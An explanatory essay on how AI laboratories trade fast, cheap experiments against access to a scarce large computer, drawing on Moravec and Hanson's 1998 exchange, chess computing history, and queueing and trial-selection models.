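# Fast iteration on cheap compute versus access to a scarce supercomputer in AI research

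## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) research depends on computers so expensive that every laboratory has to decide how to share them. Some researchers think the field advances fastest when many people can run many small, cheap experiments at the same time. Others think progress comes mainly from the largest experiments, which only a very large and therefore scarce machine can run.

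Two hypothetical laboratories each own 1,000 of the specialised chips that run AI models. The first keeps its chips in 125 separate machines of eight. It has more machines than researchers, so anyone with an idea can start a small experiment at any time. The second has wired all 1,000 chips into a single machine, and its researchers wait their turn to use it. Both laboratories have the same total compute, which is the processing work that chips do. People measure compute in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours (hours of one chip's time). The disagreement is about which laboratory will learn more in a year.

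### Training runs, and why most ideas fail

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, such as pieces of text, and measures how far its output is from the right answer. It then changes each adjustable number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The amount of computation grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. A toy network might need one chip for an hour, while the largest models need many thousands of chips for months.

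The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Research compute is the compute used for experiments and exploration instead. A typical experiment compares two runs that differ in one respect, such as the arrangement of the network's parts or the mixture of training text. Researchers usually make the comparison on a small network and hope that the large one will behave the same way. A small, cheap experiment that stands in for a large one is called a proxy run.

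Researchers usually can't work out the answer on paper, because theory rarely predicts whether a given change will help. "Machine learning research is just so empirical," Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. In the same interview, Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said that people keep long lists of ideas to try, and that the hard part is choosing among them with poor information.

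Even good researchers' ideas usually fail. Noam Shazeer of Google joked in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025) that a brilliant idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working. If that figure were right, a researcher would need fifty tries, on average, for one success. One reason for the low odds is that a new idea has to improve on a recipe that already includes the best of many earlier ideas. Another, which Shazeer and his colleague Jeff Dean pointed out, is that a bug may make a neural network only slightly worse, so nobody notices it and a good idea can look like a bad one.

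### The case for many cheap trials

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument for fast iteration runs as follows.

1. Most ideas fail.
2. Researchers can recognise the failures cheaply.
3. Each result improves the next idea.
4. Waiting and rationing reduce both the number of trials and their boldness.
5. So cheap, immediate compute yields more progress than a place in the queue for a scarce machine.

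The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He wrote, in a reply to Hanson (1998), that luck in research "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

The lottery comparison holds only if nobody can pick the winning tickets in advance. Researchers have some of this ability, which they call research taste. It is the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, one interviewee guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth vastly more than the rest. If researchers can't identify those few in advance, a laboratory has to run many experiments to find one. Evidence that the best researchers succeed with most of what they try, or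 reliably foresee what will work, would count against premise 1, since such people could do well with only a few trials.

Premise 2 depends on proxy runs. Dean advises setting up a problem at a thousandth of full scale, vetting 100,000 ideas on it, and scaling up the ones that seem promising. Those tests would use as much compute as 100 full-size runs, but the more serious worry is that their results may mislead. If a proxy run passes an idea that later fails in a larger model, the laboratory wastes some compute at the next size up and discovers the mistake. But when a proxy run rejects an idea that would have worked in a large model, probably nobody ever finds out, because nobody runs the large test. Evidence that small runs often reject good ideas, including the important ones, would therefore weaken premise 2 most.

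Premise 3 is about learning, so the order of experiments matters. Serial rounds are experiments done one after another, each designed using the last result. Parallel trials run at the same time, so the result of one can't inform the design of another. Shazeer said he would like to wake up with an idea, code it and have first results the same day. Dean added that this means experiments of an hour or two instead of two weeks. Douglas said that "cycle time separates people" in small-scale work.

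A thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), draws on the same intuition. It imagines a company with as much cumulative compute as a normal AI company, but a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff, none of them above the median. The post's guess is that the normal company would match the slow one's total progress in a tenth of its own time or less. Because the thought experiment changes the staff as well as the time, it can't isolate the value of serial rounds. One commenter also worried that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same twenty insights fifty times over.

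Premise 3 would be in doubt if researchers who fixed a whole batch of trials in advance discovered as much as researchers who chose each trial after seeing the last. That would mean results were not giving researchers ideas, and only the number of trials mattered. One of Forethought's interviewees leaned toward this view, arguing that past experiments give limited guidance about future research directions.

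Premise 4 is not obvious, because a queue doesn't by itself reduce the amount of compute available. If the second laboratory's big machine runs day and night, it does as much work as 125 small ones, and in principle it can complete as many trials of a given size. The number of trials falls only if researchers change what they do. They might drop ideas that don't seem worth a three-day wait, or use a rare turn for one large run because a small one would seem wasteful. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) predicts that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, which could leave the number of trials about the same.

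The effect on researchers' boldness can also go either way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that laboratories with very large training runs may stick to tried recipes because a failed attempt at something new costs them much more. That fits the premise. But the same essay suggests that a shortage of compute pushes poorer laboratories towards risky ideas that might save a lot of it, which conflicts with the premise. It would count against premise 4 if researchers tried just as many ideas, and just as strange ones, after their wait grew longer or their allowance shrank.

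### The case for large runs

Those who hold the opposing view agree that most ideas fail and that researchers learn from results, but they dispute premise 2. They argue that some ideas prove useful only in large runs, so a laboratory that screens everything on small runs will discard them. Finding those ideas requires large experiments, and the number a laboratory can finish in a year depends on the size and speed of its biggest machine. In their view, the largest run a laboratory can complete quickly determines how fast it makes progress, and extra small runs add little.

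One researcher who spoke to Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on models of that size could have abandoned it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the general worry that improvements whose benefits grow with scale "may appear modest at small scales", and that some methods could even make a small model worse and a large one better.

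Ideas also have to work together. Shazeer said that improvements that look good separately fail to combine well about half the time. Teams look for these conflicts by testing the improvements together at large scale. At the very largest scale, he expects no speed-up from running more experiments, because each run is a sample of one, which a roomful of people then studies to figure out what happened.

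Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed a strong form of this view in a 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, crediting "95% of progress" to the ability to run big experiments quickly. So he wanted fast results as much as advocates of small runs do. The two sides disagree about what size of experiment is worth running quickly.

People often combine this claim with a separate one, that a larger model is better even without a new idea. Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After the GPT-3 paper, which showed a model getting better at many tasks just by growing, he knew exactly what he would do with one. That is a reason to want a big machine for the final training run, but it doesn't show that a big machine is best for discovering methods. Someone could accept Karpathy's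 point and still give every researcher a small machine for exploration.

The opposing view would be much weaker if small runs ranked ideas in nearly the same order as large runs do, including the ideas that turned out to matter most. It also implies that progress should slow when frontier-scale experiments, which use nearly as much compute as the largest models of their day, become rarer. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this prediction has already failed. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near that size were possible, yet by the post's account algorithmic progress did not slow. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says that whether better algorithms alone could set off rapid AI progress depends in large part on whether the key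 improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

### Four quantities behind the word "compute"

Both sides say that researchers need "more compute", and they can mean at least four things by it.

Total compute is all the computation the laboratory's chips can do in a given period. Compute per researcher is that total divided by the number of people who run experiments. It is a limited measure of advantage. The slow company in the thought experiment has 625,000 top-end chips for each researcher, and one commenter reasonably asked how anyone would use that many.

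Turnaround time is the time from submitting an experiment to getting its result, including any wait in a queue. It excludes the time spent writing the code, which Forethought's interviewees regarded as the usual constraint on small experiments. That constraint is loosening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use AI coding agents throughout the day. If writing the code takes ten minutes instead of two days, a day in the queue becomes most of the total time. The paper warns that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

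The largest possible run is the biggest single experiment that a laboratory can finish in a reasonable time, here 30 days. It depends on how many chips can work together on one job, so a laboratory can own many chips and still be limited to small runs.

In a slightly different version of the example, the first laboratory buys 25 more machines, which brings it to 1,200 chips, and employs 100 researchers. Its machines have no fast links between them, so no run can use more than eight chips. The second laboratory keeps its 1,000 linked chips and employs 20 researchers, who take turns using the whole machine for four hours each. The standard small test takes two hours on eight chips and runs no faster on more.

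| Quantity | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,200 chips | 1,000 chips | First |
| Compute per researcher | 12 chips | 50 chips | Second |
| Turnaround time for a small test | 2 hours | up to 78 hours | First |
| Largest possible run in 30 days | 5,760 GPU-hours | 720,000 GPU-hours | Second |

The 78 hours are the worst case, for a researcher whose turn has just ended. The other 19 researchers' turns take 76 hours in total, and the test takes two more. The second laboratory's largest run is 125 times the size of the first's, but it would prevent anyone else there from running anything for the whole month.

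Over a full rotation of 80 hours, a researcher in the first laboratory with one machine could run 40 small tests in a row, working without sleep and designing each test after seeing the last result. A researcher in the second laboratory gets a four-hour turn, which has room for 250 small tests in two batches of 125. The second researcher is far ahead if each trial is an independent chance of success, like a lottery ticket. But if each result improves the next idea, the first researcher has had 40 rounds of learning instead of two, and may well have got further with less than a sixth of the tests. Premises 1 and 3 of the argument can therefore favour different laboratories.

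The second laboratory's long wait comes from its rota, which it could abandon at any time. Software can split a large linked machine into 125 small shares, hand them out on demand, and take them back when somebody needs a big run. The first laboratory can't combine its eight-chip machines into one large computer, because they lack fast links. Its machines cost less, though, because it didn't pay for those links.

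## Moravec's 1998 argument about AI's slow decades

Between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers were in roughly the same position as the first laboratory, with more and more cheap machines but no large ones. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that this set the field back thirty years, because AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful over that period, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second), which he rated as barely enough for an insect.

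### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In *Power and Presence*, another text from that year, Moravec (1998) writes that computing power doubled every two years in the 1960s and 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. These rates give nearly 17 doublings over the three decades, or a factor of about 100,000, which matches his other figure. AI researchers took almost all of this gain as cheaper machines.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
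|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | as much as a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec's accounts of the mid-1960s differ. In one, AI researchers still had $10 million supercomputers, while in the other they had already moved to medium-sized machines. After 1990 their machines could hardly get any cheaper, so researchers finally began to get faster ones. Their computers reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

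Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, attributes AI's slow decades to dilution, as the number of machines grew while funding shrank. So the field's total compute rose, but the largest run anyone could make barely changed. Turnaround time probably improved a lot. In the 1970s many people shared each PDP-10, and Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that this left each user with about a tenth of the machine. By the mid-1980s a researcher could have a whole 1-MIPS workstation and no wait.

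If quick access to a small machine were enough, AI should have sped up at that point. According to Moravec, it sped up only after 1990, when the machines themselves became faster. This counts in favour of large machines, but it depends on his impression of when progress resumed, and he had no measure of progress outside chess.

But a faster machine also gives quicker results. Moravec's *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* describes experiments with a cart that steered by television pictures and moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes. One fault in his early navigation programs sent the robot the wrong way only after about 100 metres. At the cart's pace, 100 metres takes 17 to 25 hours, so a researcher would have needed about a day to see the fault once. So part of Moravec's case for more computing power is a case for short turnaround time. In 1976 he wrote that with more power, researchers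 could compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. This is premise 3 of the argument for fast iteration.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but that with existing ideas, even a billion times more power might not be enough. He also pointed out that, on Moravec's own estimates, a full analysis of one picture should take about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only power, he could have run the program for two days and shown the result.

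That is a good objection to the claim that researchers already knew the right methods, but a weaker one to the claim that slow machines make methods hard to find. Nobody can develop a program efficiently when every test takes two days. McCarthy himself acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include the extra computing power.

In 1976 Moravec proposed a machine that would have served both sides of this disagreement. It would wire a very large number of cheap processors into one computer, with software that allocated free processors from a pool on request. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled hoping for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear to him that nobody would pay for it.

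### Who had the supercomputers

When the economist Robin Hanson asked why AI researchers hadn't used the large machines that existed during those years, Moravec answered that there were only a handful, mostly at the national laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones. Moravec said that the few million dollars spent on AI over decades wouldn't have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. (This is hard to reconcile with his own price list, which starts with AI centres using the largest computers of the day.) A smaller reason was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need so much power.

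Computer chess was the main exception. Matches against human champions brought computer makers a lot of free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, Cray and others lent their best machines. Some were supercomputers being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. In decades when Moravec saw little progress elsewhere in AI, chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS at chess.

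Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested the connection between computing power and playing strength in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in playing strength. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase. But programming methods improved as the computers did, so some of the gain statistically attributed to hardware could easily have come from better programming.

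*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes a test that separates the two better. The test ran Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, with less and less computing power. The program still played at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, which an ordinary desktop computer had in 1994. With better methods, nobody would have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. But nobody had those methods in 1994, and finding them may have taken a great many test games on much faster machines.

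A bigger machine also plays better chess because it looks further ahead, but that doesn't make it the best machine for discovering how to write chess programs. Moravec himself credited the rise in chess performance partly to "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error".

### The Connection Machine and the workstation

In 1992 Moravec had a chance to compare a scarce machine with a cheap one during a sabbatical year at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Its Connection Machine CM-2 linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. He tried to run a program on it that mapped a robot's surroundings by adding evidence along the line of each sensor reading. The readings and the map needed separate grids, which the program had to line up repeatedly, and the processors were slow to pass data to one another. He arranged the work in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS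 out of 4,096 processors.

The workstation on Moravec's desk did 20 MIPS. He told Hanson that using two of those would have been far better, cheaper and more convenient. He said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

The CM-2 was scarce, but it was also awkward to program and badly suited to this problem, and Moravec blamed the 40 MIPS on its slow communication rather than a queue for access. The case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of waiting for a machine, but it does show that a machine with thousands of processors could still be limited to small runs. Moravec thought the company's next model, the CM-5, would have been more useful, but even the smallest one cost a few million dollars.

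In *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids*, Moravec (1996) gives details that he left out of his reply to Hanson. He had gone to Thinking Machines because he expected three-dimensional maps to need a supercomputer. After seven months of intense programming, he had code about a hundred times faster than he had expected, fast enough for a workstation. Reusing one table of addresses, instead of rotating every reading separately, made the code about ten times faster. Skipping the parts of the map that a reading couldn't change saved another factor of four, and a better compiler saved a factor of 2.5. Together these changes account for the hundredfold speedup, compared with a factor of two from the supercomputer.

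Researchers could also occasionally combine cheap machines into a large one. Moravec and many others ran learning programs on a few dozen office workstations at once, for weeks at a time, over holidays. They couldn't do this routinely because the owners complained that their computers had become slow.

### Should AI have fired most of its researchers?

The exchange with Hanson took place over ten days in March 1998. Hanson asked whether the pace of progress depends on the median researcher's machine or on the largest one that any researcher can use. If it depends on the median machine, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that. If it depends on the largest machine, Moravec would have to show that no AI researcher had access to a large one between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson thought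 that some had used Connection Machines before 1990.

Moravec replied that giving the equipment from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by a hundred, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. He added that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining researcher would still have ten times as much money, because a tenth of the funding would be spread over a hundredth of the researchers. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and said that commercial competition would find "the optimum trade-off between faster typewriters and more monkeys".

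A few days later, Moravec quantified his argument with a model in which a researcher and a workstation with support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more. The cost of computing power halves every year, so a researcher who keeps spending the same amount reaches that level after about 20 annual doublings. In the model, he then fired more and more of the researchers and gave the money for their computers to those who remained.

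| Researchers | Computing power each | Full AI possible in year | Researcher-years worked by then | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | 20 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| 500 | 2 × baseline | 19 | 9,500 | $150 million |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | 17 | 2,125 | $112.5 million |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | 14 | 140 | $101 million |

The last two columns follow from his assumptions. The dates hold only if the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time, and Moravec didn't believe ten people could. He made his remark about lottery tickets in this context. He thought information technology had advanced quickly because hundreds of thousands of people had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones.

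In this model, concentrating the money on fewer researchers saves little time. Doubling each researcher's computing power brings the date forward by only one year, because the price of computing would have halved in that year anyway. Cutting 99% of the researchers and giving their funding to the rest brings it forward by six years.

All four plans spend the same $100 million a year on computers, so they have the same total compute in any given year. That total doubles every year, so by year 14 the ten researchers have used about a sixty-fourth of the compute that the thousand use by year 20. If a trial is a fixed amount of computation, the ten get a sixty-fourth as many trials. If it is a year of one person's effort, they get fewer than a hundredth as many. The ten can win only if a trial on a very large machine is worth far more than a trial on a small one, which is what advocates of large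 runs believe.

Moravec made the fourth plan look a little worse than it is, because he pooled only the computer money and left out the salaries of the 990 researchers the plan cuts. If that money also went into computers, each of the ten remaining researchers would have almost 200 times the baseline power and would reach the target in about year 13. However, he noted that an AI costing $10 million a year would have few uses. If costs kept halving, it would become as cheap as a researcher only around year 20 or 21, and by then the original thousand researchers would have reached the target on ordinary workstations.

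Hanson called this the start of a model. It didn't specify how many trials were needed, what each would cost, or how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He asked for a production function, here a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any machine speed, so that one could work out the best plan. Later models of queues, trials and rounds of learning supply parts of this function. Hanson added that if adding workers didn't reduce efficiency, the field should stop at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would try this, mostly because discoveries build on earlier ones, which Moravec's model leaves out.

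### Power, money and beliefs

Moravec mainly argues that the computing power available to each program matters. This partly favours large machines, since researchers can give a program more power by pooling money for a bigger computer. But when progress resumed in the 1990s, much of it came on ordinary computers that had become fast enough. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. Advocates of either cheap or large machines can cite this result.

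Military funding also fell sharply in the 1970s, which would have slowed research even on excellent computers. Many researchers believed they needed better theories more than faster machines, so they might not have made good use of large computers. Methods changed too, from hand-written programs to programs that learned from examples. Moravec attributed this change to faster hardware, because a program running at 100 MIPS has more settings than its programmers can adjust by hand. If he was right, the new methods were part of the effect of computing power rather than a separate explanation, but we can't establish that from the history alone.

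Hanson also saw a selection problem in Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much processing power. They preferred problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake in thinking they could reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. His reply doesn't show that their work would have moved faster with more processing power, even if he was right about the mistake.

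Wlodzislaw Duch, writing in the same peer commentary, offered the Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. It had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, but it achieved little. Duch considered speed necessary but far from sufficient. Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, whereas the computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of about a hundred million.

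In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) writes that in 2021 a simple system with far more training compute overtook the computer-vision designs he had spent months on. He attributes the slow decades to a funding system that kept each machine small while the number of researchers grew, and he thinks the rise of deep learning vindicates Moravec. That rise is good evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of it, because deep learning's total compute grew enormously at the same time.

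Moravec's argument lacks a comparison, because AI researchers had no regular use of a very large machine during those thirty years, except in chess and a few secretive or commercial fields such as spy-satellite images and oil exploration. Nobody knows what the others would have done with such a machine.

Moravec's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. He estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS and that the brain is 100,000 times larger, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to have that much power before 2030. By 2009 he more cautiously estimated that it would take another 20 to 30 years, but Grace (2015), of the forecasting group AI Impacts, found that hardware prices were in line with his earlier estimates. The fastest home graphics cards now do roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, about his figure, but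 they cost a few thousand dollars instead of the $1,000 he had in mind.

Moravec was further off about who would pay for large machines. He expected supercomputers to train the software for cheap robots, but thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up "a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to develop a humanlike mind. He concluded that AI research would have to wait until that much computing power became affordable. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on single machines to develop such a mind.

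## Models of queues, trials and rounds of learning

Hanson wanted a formula relating the number of researchers and the speed of their machines to the rate of successful trials. Nobody has a complete one, but simple mathematics can supply several parts: how long a researcher waits for a result, how much an extra trial is worth, and how much researchers gain by seeing one result before designing the next trial.

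### Waiting for a machine

Take one machine that runs one job at a time, in order of arrival. Its utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the time that it is busy. Scully and Harchol-Balter (2021), in *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints*, give it as ρ = λS, where λ is the number of jobs that arrive per hour and S is the mean length of a job in hours. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random moments and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means many short jobs and a few long ones. The mean turnaround time T is then

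T = S / (1 − ρ)

For a two-hour job, this gives a turnaround time of 4 hours on a machine that is busy half the time, 20 hours at 90% and 200 hours at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of the machine but doubles the turnaround time to 40 hours. So when a laboratory has more machines than researchers, the idle machines have some use, because they let researchers run jobs without waiting.

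Jobs in AI research can vary in length much more than this model allows. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula covers any mix of lengths. It gives the mean wait before a job starts, W, as

W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2

where c² is the variance of the job lengths divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if all jobs are equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution.

Suppose that 99% of jobs last 1 hour, 1% last 200 hours, and the machine is busy 80% of the time. The mean length is 2.99 hours and c² is about 43.9, so the mean wait is 2.99 × 4 × 22.4, or about 268 hours (11 days). If every job lasted 2.99 hours, the mean wait at the same utilisation would be 6 hours.

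The long jobs are rare, but they occupy the machine 54% of the time. More than half of new jobs therefore arrive while a long job is running, and that job has 100 hours left on average. People with short jobs are affected most. Scully and Harchol-Balter describe slowdown, which is a job's turnaround time divided by its length. In this example, the slowdown is 269 for a one-hour job and 2.3 for a 200-hour job.

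A different scheduling rule can remove almost all of the wait for short jobs. The table compares four rules for the same jobs, with the machine busy about 80% of the time under each.

| Rule | Mean turnaround, 1-hour job | Mean turnaround, 200-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 269 hours | 468 hours |
| Short jobs go first, but running jobs finish | 74 hours | 565 hours |
| Short jobs go first and interrupt long ones | 1.2 hours | 637 hours |
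| A third of the machine is reserved for short jobs | 8.8 hours | 910 hours |

Letting short jobs interrupt long ones cuts the short jobs' turnaround from 11 days to 71 minutes, but the long jobs take 36% longer. Reserving a third of the machine for short jobs works less well here, because a short job then runs at a third of the speed and either part of the machine can stand idle while jobs wait for the other. But it avoids the need to interrupt jobs. A scheduler can pause a training run only if the software has saved the run's state, and saving it takes time.

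When the scheduler knows every job's length, it can minimize mean turnaround on a single machine by always running the job with the least time remaining. Researchers often don't know how long a job will take. For that case, Scully and Harchol-Balter describe a rule that runs whichever job has had the least machine time so far. New jobs then start at once, and long jobs lose priority as they run.

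### One large machine or many small ones

Queueing theory also contains a result in favour of large machines. Compare n separate machines, each with its own queue, with one machine that is n times as fast and serves everybody. The fast machine receives n times as many jobs and finishes each in 1/n of the time, so its utilisation is the same. Its turnaround time is

T = (S/n) / (1 − ρ)

which is n times shorter. With ten machines at 90% utilisation, a two-hour job takes 20 hours. On one machine ten times as fast, it takes 2 hours including the wait. Mandelbaum and Reiman, in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, derive the same n-fold gain for n equal queues of similar jobs. Extreme variation in job lengths doesn't change this, as long as each of the separate machines would have received the same mix of jobs. The 268-hour wait would also shrink to a tenth.

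Much of this gain comes from sharing the queue rather than from the speed of the machine. If the ten small machines stay separate but take jobs from a single queue, turnaround time falls from 20 hours to about 3.3 hours, because no machine stands idle while a job waits for another. The benefit grows with the number of machines. The tutorial *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017) explains how large systems can combine short waits with high utilisation. With 125 machines sharing a queue at 90% utilisation, the mean wait is about two minutes. The second laboratory could have the same wait if it replaced its rota with 125 shares handed out on demand.

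The n-fold gain also requires that every job can use the whole machine. The two laboratories' standard test can't use more than eight chips, so running one test on 1,000 chips leaves 992 idle. For jobs like this, the large machine is no better than a collection of small machines with a good scheduler.

Mixing short and long jobs in one queue can also make the average wait longer than keeping them apart. *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives an example with two servers, each busy 83% of the time. One takes short calls of 1 minute and the other takes long calls of 10 minutes. Short calls wait 2.5 minutes on average and long calls wait 25, and the overall average is 4.55 minutes because most calls are short. When both servers take calls from one shared queue, the average wait rises to 6.15 minutes for both types of call. Long calls then wait much less,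 but short calls, which are 91% of the total, wait more than twice as long.

In their approximation for calls of two fixed lengths, sharing is certain to help both kinds of caller only if long calls last at most three times as long as short ones. A laboratory's largest training run may last hundreds of times longer than its smallest test. *How many servers are best in a dual-priority system?* (2006) reports that several slow servers often give a shorter mean turnaround than one fast server, depending on the load and how much job lengths vary. A long job occupies only one of the slow servers, leaving the others free for other jobs.

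Jobs also differ in how much of the machine they need. In *Multiserver-job Response Time under Multilevel Scaling*, Grosof and Ayhan (2025) analyse a system of n servers in which some jobs need one server and others need all n, and they relate this system to the training of large language models. When a job that needs all n servers reaches the front of the queue, the scheduler stops starting small jobs and the machine gradually empties. Suppose 125 small tests are running, with random lengths averaging two hours. The last one finishes after 10.8 hours on average, and 82% of the machine's capacity goes unused in that time.

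Grosof and Ayhan controlled for how close the system was to the most work it could handle, and found that queues are longest when small and large jobs make up similar shares of the work. Queues were much shorter when either kind dominated. This supports separate machines for exploration and for large runs, at least under first come, first served. But data centres use backfilling, which starts small jobs in the gaps while a large job waits, and mathematicians know much less about how well that works.

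Servers can also be partly shared. *A Fluid-Diffusion-Hybrid Limiting Approximation for Priority Systems with Fast and Slow Customers* proves that reserving a small number of servers for quick jobs is sometimes the best design for a very large system. Van Dijk and van der Sluis found that letting calls overflow to the other server under certain conditions can beat both full sharing and full separation.

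The formulas measure time from when a job enters the queue. If a researcher first has to write an application and wait six weeks for a committee's decision, those six weeks must be added to the total, and a faster machine doesn't shorten them.

### The value of an extra trial

If the value of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 10 random ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.51 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it, so each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before.

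These figures assume that a trial reveals an idea's true value, but a small proxy run reveals it imperfectly. Let r be the correlation between the results of small runs and full-size runs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. An idea that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean in a small run is, on average, 3r standard deviations above the mean at full size. The expected value of the best-looking idea must therefore be multiplied by r.

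Suppose that one full-size run costs as much as 100 small ones. A laboratory can then afford either 10 full-size runs, worth 1.54, or 1,000 small runs, worth 3.24r. The small runs are better if r is greater than 1.54/3.24, or about 0.475, which isn't a very demanding condition. Small runs need to be more accurate when their cost advantage is smaller. If a full-size run cost only ten times as much as a small one, the choice would be between 10 full-size runs and 100 small ones, and r would have to exceed 0.61.

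A laboratory could also combine the two strategies, spending half of its compute on 500 small runs and the other half on testing the five best-looking ideas at full size. When r is 0.475, the two pure strategies tie at 1.54, while the mixed strategy yields about 2.3. The mixed strategy beats ten full-size runs whenever r is greater than about 0.15, because the small runs only have to produce a shortlist that is better than a random one, rather than identify the best idea.

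The normal distribution may be the wrong assumption. One of Forethought's interviewees guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, and Moravec's remark about lottery tickets also suggests rare, large successes. In one simple heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an idea is worth more than x times the minimum is 1/x², and the average idea is worth twice the minimum.

| Number of trials | Best idea, normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Best idea, heavy-tailed distribution (multiples of the minimum) |
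|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56.1 |

With heavy tails, every tenfold increase in trials roughly triples the value of the best idea. Small runs can also be much less reliable and still be worthwhile. Suppose the winner of the small runs keeps its full value at large scale with probability q and is otherwise worthless. A thousand small runs then beat ten full-size runs if q is greater than 5.7/56.1, or about 10%.

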